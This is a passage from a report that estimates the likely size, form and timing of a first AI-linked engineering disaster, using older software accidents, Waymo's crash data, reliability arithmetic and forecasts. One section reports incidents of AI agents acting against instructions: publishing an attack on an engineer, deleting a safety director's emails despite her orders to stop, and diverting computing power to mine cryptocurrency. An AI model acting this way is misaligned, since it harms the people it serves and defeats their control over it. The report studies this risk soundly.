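AI makes this condition more likely wherever a person supervises it, and increasingly so as the AI improves, because a supervisor who sees an error once a year is less ready for the next one than a supervisor who sees an error every hour. Leveson's 2026 forecast that AI in process control will leave plant operators more confused rests on similar reasoning. Waymo has avoided the problem by removing the driver, so its safety depends much more on the software and on the company's decisions about where to use it.

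### People in the path

Putting AI in control of a machine does not change how many people are near it. A single car failure usually endangers the people in the car and a few nearby, so in this respect a car is closer to the Therac-25 than to the 737 MAX. The same software in a plant or an airliner could endanger many more people. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems, without any reported physical damage.

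For this reason, Maas thinks cars are a misleading example. He believes people who picture AI accidents as robot or car crashes will underestimate how often errors occur in connected systems and how far they spread. He applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI and argues that many AI systems are opaque and act faster than a person can follow. He also cites the engineer Mary Cummings's research on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer without checking it.

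Maas thinks the danger is smaller where a person has time to review the output before anything irreversible happens, and where everyone involved wants the system to be safe and has reason to share lessons, as in healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure. He expects the worst problems in war, where speed is an advantage and opponents try to deceive each other's systems. By his account, AI should be less dangerous in the power grids and hospitals involved in the older accidents than in war.

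In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe (2022) of Delft University of Technology draws on Leveson instead of Perrow, and argues that her lessons from older software apply to AI. Three of those lessons are that reliable components do not make a system safe, that operators' errors are a product of their environment, and that systems drift towards greater risk over time. Uber's decision to put one person in each car instead of two fits the lesson about drift.

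Kroll and colleagues agree that AI is not so new that engineers must reinvent safety for it, and they criticise developers for treating a model's good test scores as proof that the whole system is safe. They are right about the Tempe crash, where a better classifier would have helped, but so would Volvo's automatic braking, a second operator or a program that kept its records. Their argument is weaker as a prediction, because if accidents depend on the whole system, the Therac-25's failures can show what can go wrong with AI but not how often.

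### Fewer injuries than human drivers

The best available data suggest that AI makes driving safer, at least for Waymo, although the conditions discussed so far would lead us to expect the opposite. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

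| Crashes that injured someone | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving a single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Across all types of crash, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer that caused an injury and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The smallest reduction in the table is for rear-end collisions, where the other driver may have failed to stop.

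This is Waymo's own analysis, and the comparison is difficult because people do not report all their crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. If people reported every crash, the reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 percent. Waymo does not apply this correction to its 95 percent figure for serious injuries.

Insurance claims provide separate evidence because they do not rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than among human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

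There is therefore strong evidence that AI has prevented injuries, but only for one company on one kind of road. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars entered closed lanes, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that MCAS's good record on the KC-46 was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX, although the two planes used different versions of the system. A good record on city streets likewise does not carry over to freeways, because the roads differ.

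The record is also consistent with the conditions for an accident, because they concern how much harm a failure does once it happens, while crash rates depend on both that harm and how often failures happen. A machine can make fewer mistakes than people and still have no protection against the ones it makes.

### How many miles would be enough?

The rule about 5,000 tests has an equivalent for a system that runs continuously. If it fails at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). To be confident to degree C that the true rate is below r, testers need to run it without a failure for

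T = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test has to last about three times the average interval between failures that the testers want to demonstrate. Airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in each system. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours, which is 342,000 years for one copy or 342 years for 1,000 copies running day and night.

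Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the formula to cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

Uber had far too little experience to judge its system this way. Its cars had made about 50,000 trips on the 11.2-mile Tempe loop. Even if every trip covered the whole loop, the total was 560,000 miles, which could rule out only a death rate higher than one per 187,000 miles. Human drivers have about one death per 92 million miles.

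Waymo has come much further. It was driving over 4 million miles a week early in 2026, so it must have passed 275 million miles in July. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which would lower the requirement to between 214 and 272 million miles. Ten years ago, the 275-million-mile requirement seemed a reason to think that nobody could prove such cars safe by driving them.

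But the formula assumes no deaths. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, against 58 expected. If one of the three was fatal, the multiplier rises from 3.0 to 4.7 and the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach around April 2027. The national death rate also includes deaths on fast rural roads, so it may be too easy a standard for cars that mostly drive in cities.

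Waymo's 275 million miles to June 2026 would not be enough to reveal a rare fault either. At an average of 25 miles per hour, they amount to about 11 million hours. A fault as rare as the one in Qantas Flight 72's data unit, which occurred about once in 43 million hours, could be present in every car in the fleet and still have about a 77 percent chance of not having appeared yet.

### Can quick updates replace proof?

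Supporters of self-driving cars can reasonably reply that even if nobody can prove a learned system safe in advance, its owner can monitor every car and correct them all remotely. AECL's engineers had to visit hospitals, and the FDA took about 20 months to recommend an end to routine treatment. A company with a connected fleet could stop every car within hours.

Waymo's recalls partly support this. Nobody had been hurt, but California barred the company's cars from freeways within days of the incidents on 9 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips throughout the country.

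A correction that is sent out quickly may not work. In late 2025 Waymo updated its whole fleet because its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update, and NHTSA opened an investigation in November 2026 to find out why.

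Waymo's failures in closed lanes followed a similar course. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 cars that might enter closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). It returned to freeways that summer, and its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. It had no remedy ready when it filed the November recall (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The correction for police hand signals reached the last car about six months after the crash in May.

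One likely reason is that engineers cannot repair a learned system by finding the wrong instruction and changing it, as AECL did with its counter. They have to add examples or rules and then measure whether the behaviour improves, which is hard when the situation is rare. Waymo's cars might pass thousands of school buses correctly before one makes the mistake again.

Updates also weaken the evidence from mileage. The formula assumes that the system stays the same, so strictly speaking every change to the driving software restarts the count. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need 16 months to drive 275 million miles with a single version. In the 12 months to November 2026, it updated how its cars respond to school buses and police hand signals, and by then it was still working on the freeway problem. The earlier miles are still useful evidence, because most of the software probably stays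 the same between versions. But a change can leave the real fault in place, as AECL's did after the Hamilton accident.

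## How large would a first serious AI-linked disaster be?

The older accidents provide rough numbers for estimating how many people one faulty AI system might kill before its owner stops it. Waymo's mileage shows only how often its cars injure people.

### Four numbers to multiply

The toll of a fault depends on how many units share it, how often each unit fails, how long the units stay in service after the first accident, and how many people each failure reaches:

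expected further toll = units sharing the fault × failure rate per unit × withdrawal time × people reached per failure

Withdrawal time starts at the first accident, so the formula covers only later harm. Adding the victims of the first accident gives the total.

Hospitals had eleven Therac-25s, and about 20 months passed between the Marietta overdose and the FDA's recommendation to stop routine treatment. Five more overdoses happened in those 220 machine-months, or one per 44 machine-months. The formula gives 11 × 1/44 × 20 × 1 = 5 further overdoses, or six including the Marietta patient.

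This result is circular, because the failure rate comes from the same accidents. The formula is more useful for estimating what would have changed the toll. If AECL had stopped the machines two months after the Marietta overdose, the expected number of further overdoses would have been 0.5 instead of 5.

Suppose that an average of 300 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft were flying during the 135 days between the Lion Air crash and the grounding. They would have accumulated about 111 aircraft-years, with one further crash. As a rough check, we can apply the same rate to the 17 months of passenger service before the Lion Air crash (a figure from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure). If an average of 125 aircraft were flying then, they accumulated about 177 aircraft-years, and the rate implies 1.6 crashes, compared with the one that occurred, the Lion Air crash itself.

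| | Therac-25 | 737 MAX | Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sharing the fault | 11 machines | About 300 aircraft (assumed) | 1 rocket in flight |
| Failure rate | 1 overdose per 44 machine-months | 1 crash per 111 aircraft-years | Failed on its first flight |
| Withdrawal time | 20 months | 135 days | None, since ESA corrected the software before the next flight |
| People reached per failure | 1 | 189 and 157 | 0 |
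| Deaths | About 3 | 346 | 0 |

The Therac-25 failed six times and MCAS only twice, but MCAS killed more than 100 times as many people because each failure endangered everyone on board a plane. The Ariane 5 failure killed nobody because it put nobody in danger.

If the FAA had grounded the fleet a week after the Lion Air crash, the expected number of further deaths would have been about 9 (7/135 of a crash, at 173 people per crash) instead of 173. But the 189 people on the Lion Air flight would still have died, because a quick withdrawal can't reduce the toll of the first accident. The FAA's own estimate of up to 15 crashes over the fleet's life came from a similar multiplication, with decades as the time to withdrawal.

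### One failure that reaches everyone

The 2003 blackout does not fit this formula well. More than 100 utilities needed the correction to GE's alarm software. At one failure in its three million hours of use, 100 copies left uncorrected for another six months would have produced about 0.15 further failures (100 × 4,380 hours ÷ 3,000,000). Withdrawal time therefore hardly mattered. Nearly all the harm came from one failure that reached 50 million people at once and added a small risk to each of them. For such an event, a simpler formula works better:

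expected toll = people reached × added risk of death per person

New York City had about 90 excess deaths among roughly 8 million people, or one per 90,000. The added risk of death depends on how long the power stays off, how hot it is, and how many people rely on lifts or on medical equipment at home. Nobody can measure this risk in advance, and any error in estimating it produces a proportional error in the predicted toll. If the risk had been one in 9,000, the same software fault would have led to about 900 deaths in the city.

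An AI fault in a power grid or water supply would probably follow this formula, while an AI fault in a car or radiation machine would probably follow the earlier formula.

### How the threshold changes the answer

The OECD's definition of an AI disaster has no minimum number of deaths. In Globaia's summary of the OECD's terms, a disaster can be localised and immediate or widespread and prolonged. A forecaster who wants a number must therefore choose a threshold, and the choice largely determines the forecast. The seven fatal cases in Prokop's list show by how much:

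| Deaths needed to count | Cases that qualify | Median toll | Average toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 58 |
| 10 | 3 | 28 | 130 |
| 100 | 1 | 346 | 346 |

If "disaster" means at least 100 deaths, the 737 MAX is the only evidence for its size. The share of fatal accidents that grow that large is also uncertain. One of the seven fatal cases did (14 percent), but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from below 1 percent to about 58 percent.

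The seven tolls roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which the share of accidents that reach a given size falls by a constant factor each time the size grows tenfold. If every accident on the list kills at least one person, the share with at least x deaths is

share = x^(−α)

The best-fitting α is the number of cases divided by the sum of the logarithms of their tolls, which is 7 ÷ 16.3, or about 0.43. This predicts that 37 percent of fatal accidents kill at least 10 people and 14 percent kill at least 100. The actual shares are 43 and 14 percent.

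With this α, the median death toll among accidents above any threshold would be about five times the threshold (2^(1/0.43) ≈ 5), or about 50 deaths for a threshold of 10 and 500 for a threshold of 100. Because α is below 1, the average death toll never settles on a fixed value, however many accidents happen.

Seven cases are too few to establish such a law. Lists like Prokop's also leave out many small accidents, so the true curve probably falls faster. For an accident with at least ten deaths, her cases suggest a toll of around 30 to 50 and about a one-in-three chance of passing 100, though that chance is more likely too high than too low.

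### Which past cases count?

These estimates assume that a first AI-linked disaster will resemble older software accidents, most of them in aerospace. But such a disaster also belongs to other classes of events, which could give different estimates. An insurer faces the same problem when estimating the chance that a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die within ten years, because 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners die at different rates.

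Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It clearly affects anyone who defines probability as a frequency within a class, and in 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it affects the other main accounts of probability too. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as the basic kind, so that a probability always depends on a stated condition. A forecaster who follows him would predict the toll of the first AI disaster only on the assumption that it resembles a particular set of cases.

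Three rival classes give very different answers:

| Reference class | Toll it suggests | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Older fatal software accidents | Median 5 deaths, largest 346 | AI takes over the same kinds of machine and fails about as badly |
| Driver-assistance crashes | One death or none | AI controls small machines that fail separately |
| Mass IT outages | Few deaths that anyone can trace, but billions of dollars | Many computers take the same faulty update, but do not control dangerous equipment |
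| Industrial disasters | Up to thousands of deaths | AI controls a large store of poison or energy near a city, and the other safeguards fail too |

Driver assistance has the most current evidence of any class. The Tesla crashes that NHTSA began to examine in October 2025 injured fewer than two people per crash on average. A forecast based on this class is low because each crash counts as a separate accident. If the same fault killed one person in each of 200 crashes over three years, those crashes would count as 200 small accidents rather than a disaster.

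The best-known IT outage began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines and hospitals had trouble for days. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. The outage is the best example of how many machines a single mistake can reach before anyone can react, although financial loss alone would not make such an outage an AI-linked engineering disaster.

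In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed several thousand people within days. Some estimates that include later deaths exceed 15,000. Several systems meant to contain the gas were out of service or too weak. Software did not cause the leak, and the toll depended on how much poison the plant stored and how many people lived nearby. Bhopal is also the worst accident of its kind, so it overstates the toll of a typical industrial accident, just as the 737 MAX crashes overstate the toll of a typical software fault.

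Even a small chance of the worst class of disaster can dominate the average death toll. A forecaster who thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the first AI disaster resembles Bhopal, with 4,000 deaths, adds 80 deaths to the expected toll but barely changes the median.

The choice of average matters within a class too. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated the risk of human extinction from AI based on other alleged threats, such as asteroids, supernovae and bioterrorism. The arithmetic mean of their estimated odds was 0.00539 percent. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to the largest estimates, was 0.000365 percent, about 15 times lower.

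For a first accident with at least one death, driver assistance is the most suitable reference class, and Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe already fits it. For a first accident with at least ten deaths, older software accidents are a better guide, because a single car rarely has that many people in its path. Disasters like Bhopal become relevant only if companies give AI control of plants that could kill thousands and also weaken the other safeguards.

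### Would AI make disasters larger?

The strongest reason to expect larger disasters is that many sites may share one model. A hospital, a water company and a factory could buy different products that all rely on the same model, and a change to that model could affect all of them on the same day. Ariane 5's two guidance computers also shared a fault, but both were on the same rocket, so their failure affected only one launch.

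Shared faults are not new, however. Prokop thinks many, if not all, of her 55 incidents could count as common-cause failures. She recommends choosing protection according to how critical the system is and how quickly a failure takes effect. A safety monitor or a separately written backup can act at once, while a correction sent from the ground takes time.

There are also good reasons to expect smaller disasters. Besides correcting machines remotely, a company can release an update to 1 percent of them, wait, and continue only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike could have done this, but it sent its update to all customers at once. It began releasing such updates in stages only afterwards.

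**Hypothetical example.** Suppose an AI system sets the doses on 10,000 hospital infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins. An update contains a fault, and every failure kills one patient. (In reality nurses would save many of them.)

| How the fault behaves | What the supplier does | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Each pump fails at random, about once in a million hours | Stops all pumps 30 days after the first death | About 8 |
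| Same | Restores the old version within a day | About 1 |
| Every pump fails as soon as it receives the update | Updates all pumps at once | 10,000 |
| Same | Updates 1 percent of the pumps first | 100 |
| Every pump fails at midnight on a date some months later | Updates 1 percent first, then the rest | 10,000 |

The random fault produces one failure every 100 hours across all the pumps, so remote withdrawal prevents most of the deaths. A staged release would do little against this fault. In a one-week trial, 100 pumps run for a total of 16,800 hours, and the fault has only a 1.7 percent chance of appearing in that time. A staged release works best when the update itself triggers the failure, as in the CrowdStrike outage. Neither measure helps against a fault that triggers at a set time. The timer fault that shut down the air traffic centre near Los Angeles was of this kind, though it affected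 only one centre.

A shared fault does not by itself raise the expected number of deaths. If each pump has the same chance of failing each year, the average toll is the same whether the pumps fail one by one or all together. But when they fail together, most years have no deaths, a few have very many, and the pumps are withdrawn too late. So AI systems with remote updates will probably make the typical accident smaller and the worst one larger. No AI accident has yet been large enough to test this.

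An AI system may also fail less often than the people or software it replaces, as Waymo's cars seem to. That would delay the first disaster but not make it smaller.

### What forecasters expect

The most recent large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which ran from 19 May to 10 June. It asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Most expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

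Two forecasting websites host questions about events sooner than that. Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by its users. Its question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has a lower monetary threshold than a companion question. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price serves as the probability. Its question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths are enough on their own. Another, *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident*, concerns a single accident with at least 500 deaths.

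| Source | Event | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or $100 billion by the end of 2050 | May–June 2026 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion before 2032 | Undated; October 2025 | 75%; 80% |
| Metaculus | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion before 2032 | Undated; October 2025 | 25%; 40% |
| Manifold | $1 billion, counting deaths, by the end of 2030 | October 2025 | 71% |
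| Manifold | One accident with 500 deaths before 2028 | December 2025 | 21% |

The October 2025 Metaculus figures appeared beside an older question on the site. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and it did not happen.

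The forecasts seem to conflict. If a major event happens, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave it a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplied by the 62 percent chance that one happens, that is about 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. Metaculus forecasters gave the event in their question an 80 percent chance of happening before 2032. An AI-driven event with 100 deaths would satisfy both questions, so if the two groups agreed, at most about 16 of the 80 points could come from such events. The rest would have to come from events that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and killed few people, like the CrowdStrike outage. The groups may also disagree.

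The questions' resolution criteria would exclude some of the accidents in the reference class. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Metaculus questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly and exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. Investigators blamed negligence for much of the 2003 blackout. Manifold's 500-death market requires an official investigation to name AI as the direct cause, not just a contributing factor, but Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors for the Lion Air crash. A separate Manifold market on loss of control does not count systems that were operating as designed, as MCAS was.

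The $1 billion market might also not count a disaster caused by AI-written code, even if it met this report's definition of an AI-linked engineering disaster. One trader suggested that the event might already have happened, if ChatGPT or something similar had written the CrowdStrike bug. The market's creator replied that he would hesitate to blame the AI if a person had reviewed and submitted the code. By contrast, a Manifold market on 1,000 deaths counts deaths in self-driving cars that accumulate over years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers.

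Some of the numbers come from very few people, such as the six traders in the 500-death market. On another set of Manifold markets, the LessWrong post found a 55 percent chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people and a 56 percent chance that one would kill at least 10,000, which is impossible because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Opinions can also change quickly. Between July and October 2025, traders in Manifold's $1 billion market lowered their estimate of the chance of such an event by the end of 2026 from 34 to 25 percent, but left their estimate for 2030 at 71 percent.

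Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems* comes closest to forecasting the size of such a disaster. It covers how much harm an AI system will cause within three days by 2027. In December 2025 it gave a 64 percent chance that the worst event would stay below 100 deaths or $100 million. But the expected value was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, because of a 5 percent chance of more than 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. The market had only three traders, so its numbers are weak evidence, but they show how one unlikely outcome can determine an average.

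In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists also gave high probabilities to much larger harms. Late in 2025, they rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, seeing one another's reasons and revising their answers. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 10 percent or more if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons.

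These numbers are hard to take literally. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10 percent and the other six at 5 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 89 percent. The risks overlap, so the experts' estimates need not imply a chance that high, and Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The scale is also too coarse for engineering accidents. The category below "catastrophic" extends up to a million deaths, so it groups the 737 MAX crashes with disasters thousands of times larger.

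The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimated a 1 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly, and a 0.08 percent chance if it progresses slowly.

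## What form would a first AI-linked disaster take, and how soon would it be recognised?

The older accidents are a better guide to the form of a first AI-linked disaster than to its size. Their death tolls ranged from zero to 346, but they had several similarities in how they began and how people explained them. The radiation overdoses in Panama are a useful fifth case because an international team investigated them within months.

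### Several accidents instead of one

The Therac-25 overdosed six patients, and MCAS caused two crashes. The type of data unit that failed on Qantas Flight 72 had malfunctioned on the same aircraft two years earlier. In Panama, one error affected 28 patients.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) explains how the accident happened. The hospital's planning program accepted at most four shielding blocks for each beam. In August 2000 a doctor wanted five, so the staff found a way to enter several blocks as if they were one. When they traced the blocks in a certain way, the program calculated a treatment time about twice as long as it should have. It displayed no warning and drew the same diagram as for a correct entry. Nobody checked the new method by hand, and the hospital used it until March 2001.

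The Ariane 5 failure and the 2003 blackout were single events. Only one rocket had flown with the fault, and GE's alarm program failed so rarely that utilities received a fix before it failed again. A series of accidents is therefore most likely when many copies of the software are in use and each failure harms few people. That describes cars and medical devices better than power grids, where the first accident may also be the largest.

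How long a series of accidents lasts depends on how easily people can connect an accident to the software. If each accident has a chance q of leading someone to the fault, it takes an average of 1/q accidents to find it. Fritz Hager reproduced the Therac-25's fault after the fifth overdose, which matches the average if q is one in five. Investigators identified MCAS after one 737 MAX crash because the aircraft carried a flight recorder. If recording raises q from one in five to one in two, the average falls from five accidents to two.

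### The first suspects

People usually blamed something more familiar before they blamed the software. AECL's engineers suggested an electric shock, and the hospital in Yakima X-rayed a heating pad. After the blackout, some people suspected a computer worm or al-Qaeda. Doctors in Panama noticed early symptoms in some patients but did not realise how serious they were. Prosecutors later charged three physicists from the hospital there.

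The prediction that people will first blame operators or maintenance has only moderate support. It fits Panama and the Lion Air crash, where mechanics and pilots made real mistakes. It also fits the death in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. It does not fit the Therac-25, because AECL told the Yakima hospital that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the burn. The broader prediction that people will first suspect a familiar cause fits almost every case.

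AI may reverse this pattern where people can see it at work. It was clear from the start that a self-driving car had killed Elaine Herzberg, and a driver who has just crashed a Tesla may blame the software even when it was not at fault. But if a program suggests the wrong dose and a nurse gives it, people are likely to suspect the nurse first.

### Software in the wrong surroundings

A first AI disaster will probably involve software that works as its developers intended in a situation they did not plan for, as in several earlier failures. Ariane 5 had a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, the rocket its guidance code came from. The Patriot battery ran for longer than its specification assumed. Panama's radiotherapy planning program was designed for four shielding blocks and received data for five. Uber's self-driving software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

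The evidence for this prediction is strong. Leveson and Turner traced most computer-related accidents to flawed requirements rather than coding errors, and Prokop's list partly confirms this. There is little reason to think training a program on examples would make unplanned situations less of a problem.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, expects a stranger kind of failure. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, argues that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, are already acting against people's instructions. He cites three incidents from early 2026:

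- An agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code.
- Another agent deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta while she repeatedly told it to stop.
- A third agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

None of these incidents injured anyone, and Krueger, who founded an organisation that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, acknowledges that the cause of the third is unknown. But the older accidents are not evidence against his view, because none of the programs involved could choose its own steps towards a goal, so none could have failed in this way. The older record is a good guide to an AI system that steers a car or sets a dose, but a poor guide to agents that can reach many other systems.

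### The Airbus A320 in 2025

Airlines and regulators dealt with a recent software problem much faster than with any of the older ones. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320, cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark, pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries.

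According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), the agency learned of the incident the same day and opened an investigation the next. It collected the flight recorders, and its investigators were present when the French company Thales examined the computers that control the elevators and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. Airbus reviewed the flight-control system and identified the computers' software design as a possible factor.

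On 28 November Airbus told airlines to act. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers, version L104, before each aircraft's next flight after 29 November. The replacement was an earlier version, L103+. An aircraft still awaiting the work could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do it. EASA warned that in the worst case the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

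The FAA issued a matching order on the same day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 American aircraft might need the change, which would take about three hours of work per aircraft. According to Airbus (2025), fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft worldwide still needed it on 1 December.

### Arguments about the cause

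The A320's quick correction left the cause of the failure unsettled. Airbus said in its 28 November statement that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need. Radiation can do this by changing a single bit in a computer's memory. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says that the dive probably happened while one flight-control computer was taking over from another. Both accounts may be right, since corrupted data could cause such a switch or make it go wrong.

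Others offered different explanations. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that the passengers' lawyers allege JetBlue knew about a recurring autopilot glitch during these switches. A post on a safety mailing list, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, quotes Thales's statement to Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question. A contributor to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter, SCSC (2026), suspected that version L104 had added a function without a cross-check from the other channels, but said he could only guess.

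In July 2026, EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The causes of the Ariane 5 failure, the blackout and both 737 MAX crashes were also disputed, so the best-supported prediction is that people will dispute the software's role in a first AI disaster.

AI could add to these disputes because more companies may be involved. A hospital might buy one company's dosing program that uses another company's model, and the hospital and both companies could blame one another or the nurse. If an AI system wrote the faulty code, investigators might not be able to tell.

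### How long the faults stayed in use

Withdrawal time is the time it takes to find the fault plus the time it takes to remove the faulty system from use.

| Case | First to last accident | First accident to diagnosis | Diagnosis to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | 19 months | 10 months, for the Tyler fault | 10 months |
| Panama | About 7 months | About 7 months | About 2 months before other countries heard of it |
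| 737 MAX | 132 days | About a week | About 4 months |
| A320 | Only one known accident | 29 days at most | About 3 days for nearly all aircraft |

The overdoses in Panama could not be reported until someone recognised them. Once the hospital understood the error, other hospitals with similar programs still needed a warning. According to NRC's *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001), the IAEA told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission about the overdoses on 21 May 2001. The Commission then alerted American users without waiting for full details.

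Investigators needed only weeks to diagnose the airliner faults, while the radiotherapy faults took months. Aviation was faster because airlines must report serious events, aircraft carry recorders, and regulators such as EASA and the FAA can ground a fleet. The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot ground aircraft itself.

The FAA took four months to ground the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash, although it had recorder data within a week and the same power to act as in the A320 case. The A320 had an earlier software version that mechanics could install in about three hours, but every 737 MAX had MCAS, so grounding it would have kept hundreds of aircraft out of service for an unknown time. The FAA also believed that pilots could handle an MCAS failure. In the A320 case, EASA and the FAA did not rely on pilots, although the autopilot had corrected the dive without the pilots' help. The 737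 MAX crashes may have made both agencies more cautious.

The owner of an AI system can often restore an earlier version even faster than airlines did. This would help if an update had introduced the fault, as the A320's new software version apparently did. It would not have helped in Tempe, where the weaknesses were part of Uber's design. A supplier might hesitate to withdraw a new version that many customers had come to depend on, because doing so would disrupt them immediately while the danger was still uncertain.

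### Which protections AI systems have in 2026

Safeguards against AI accidents depend mostly on the industry that uses the AI. If an AI system controls part of an airliner, the usual reporting rules and recorders apply, and regulators can ground the aircraft. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Self-driving cars also record detailed data, and California can suspend a company's permit, as it did with Cruise. A 1990 law requires American hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, but many device failures still go unreported.

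AI used outside these industries has weaker protections. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Krueger therefore overstates the difference in writing that AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, do not have to report incidents or allow outside investigations. But the California law is aimed mainly at catastrophic risks, stolen models and loss of control, so a wrong dose given by a hospital program would probably not have to be reported. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that controls critical infrastructure, do not apply yet.

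Krueger is closer to the truth about investigations. No agency investigates AI accidents in general as the NTSB investigates transport accidents, and investigators cannot simply collect a company's logs as they would a flight recorder. They would therefore probably trace a car or aircraft accident to the software within days or weeks, but a hospital accident could take months, as in Panama. If several products used the same model, each company might see a single odd accident, as each Therac-25 hospital did, and only the model's supplier might be able to see the pattern.

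### Scenarios for the first disaster

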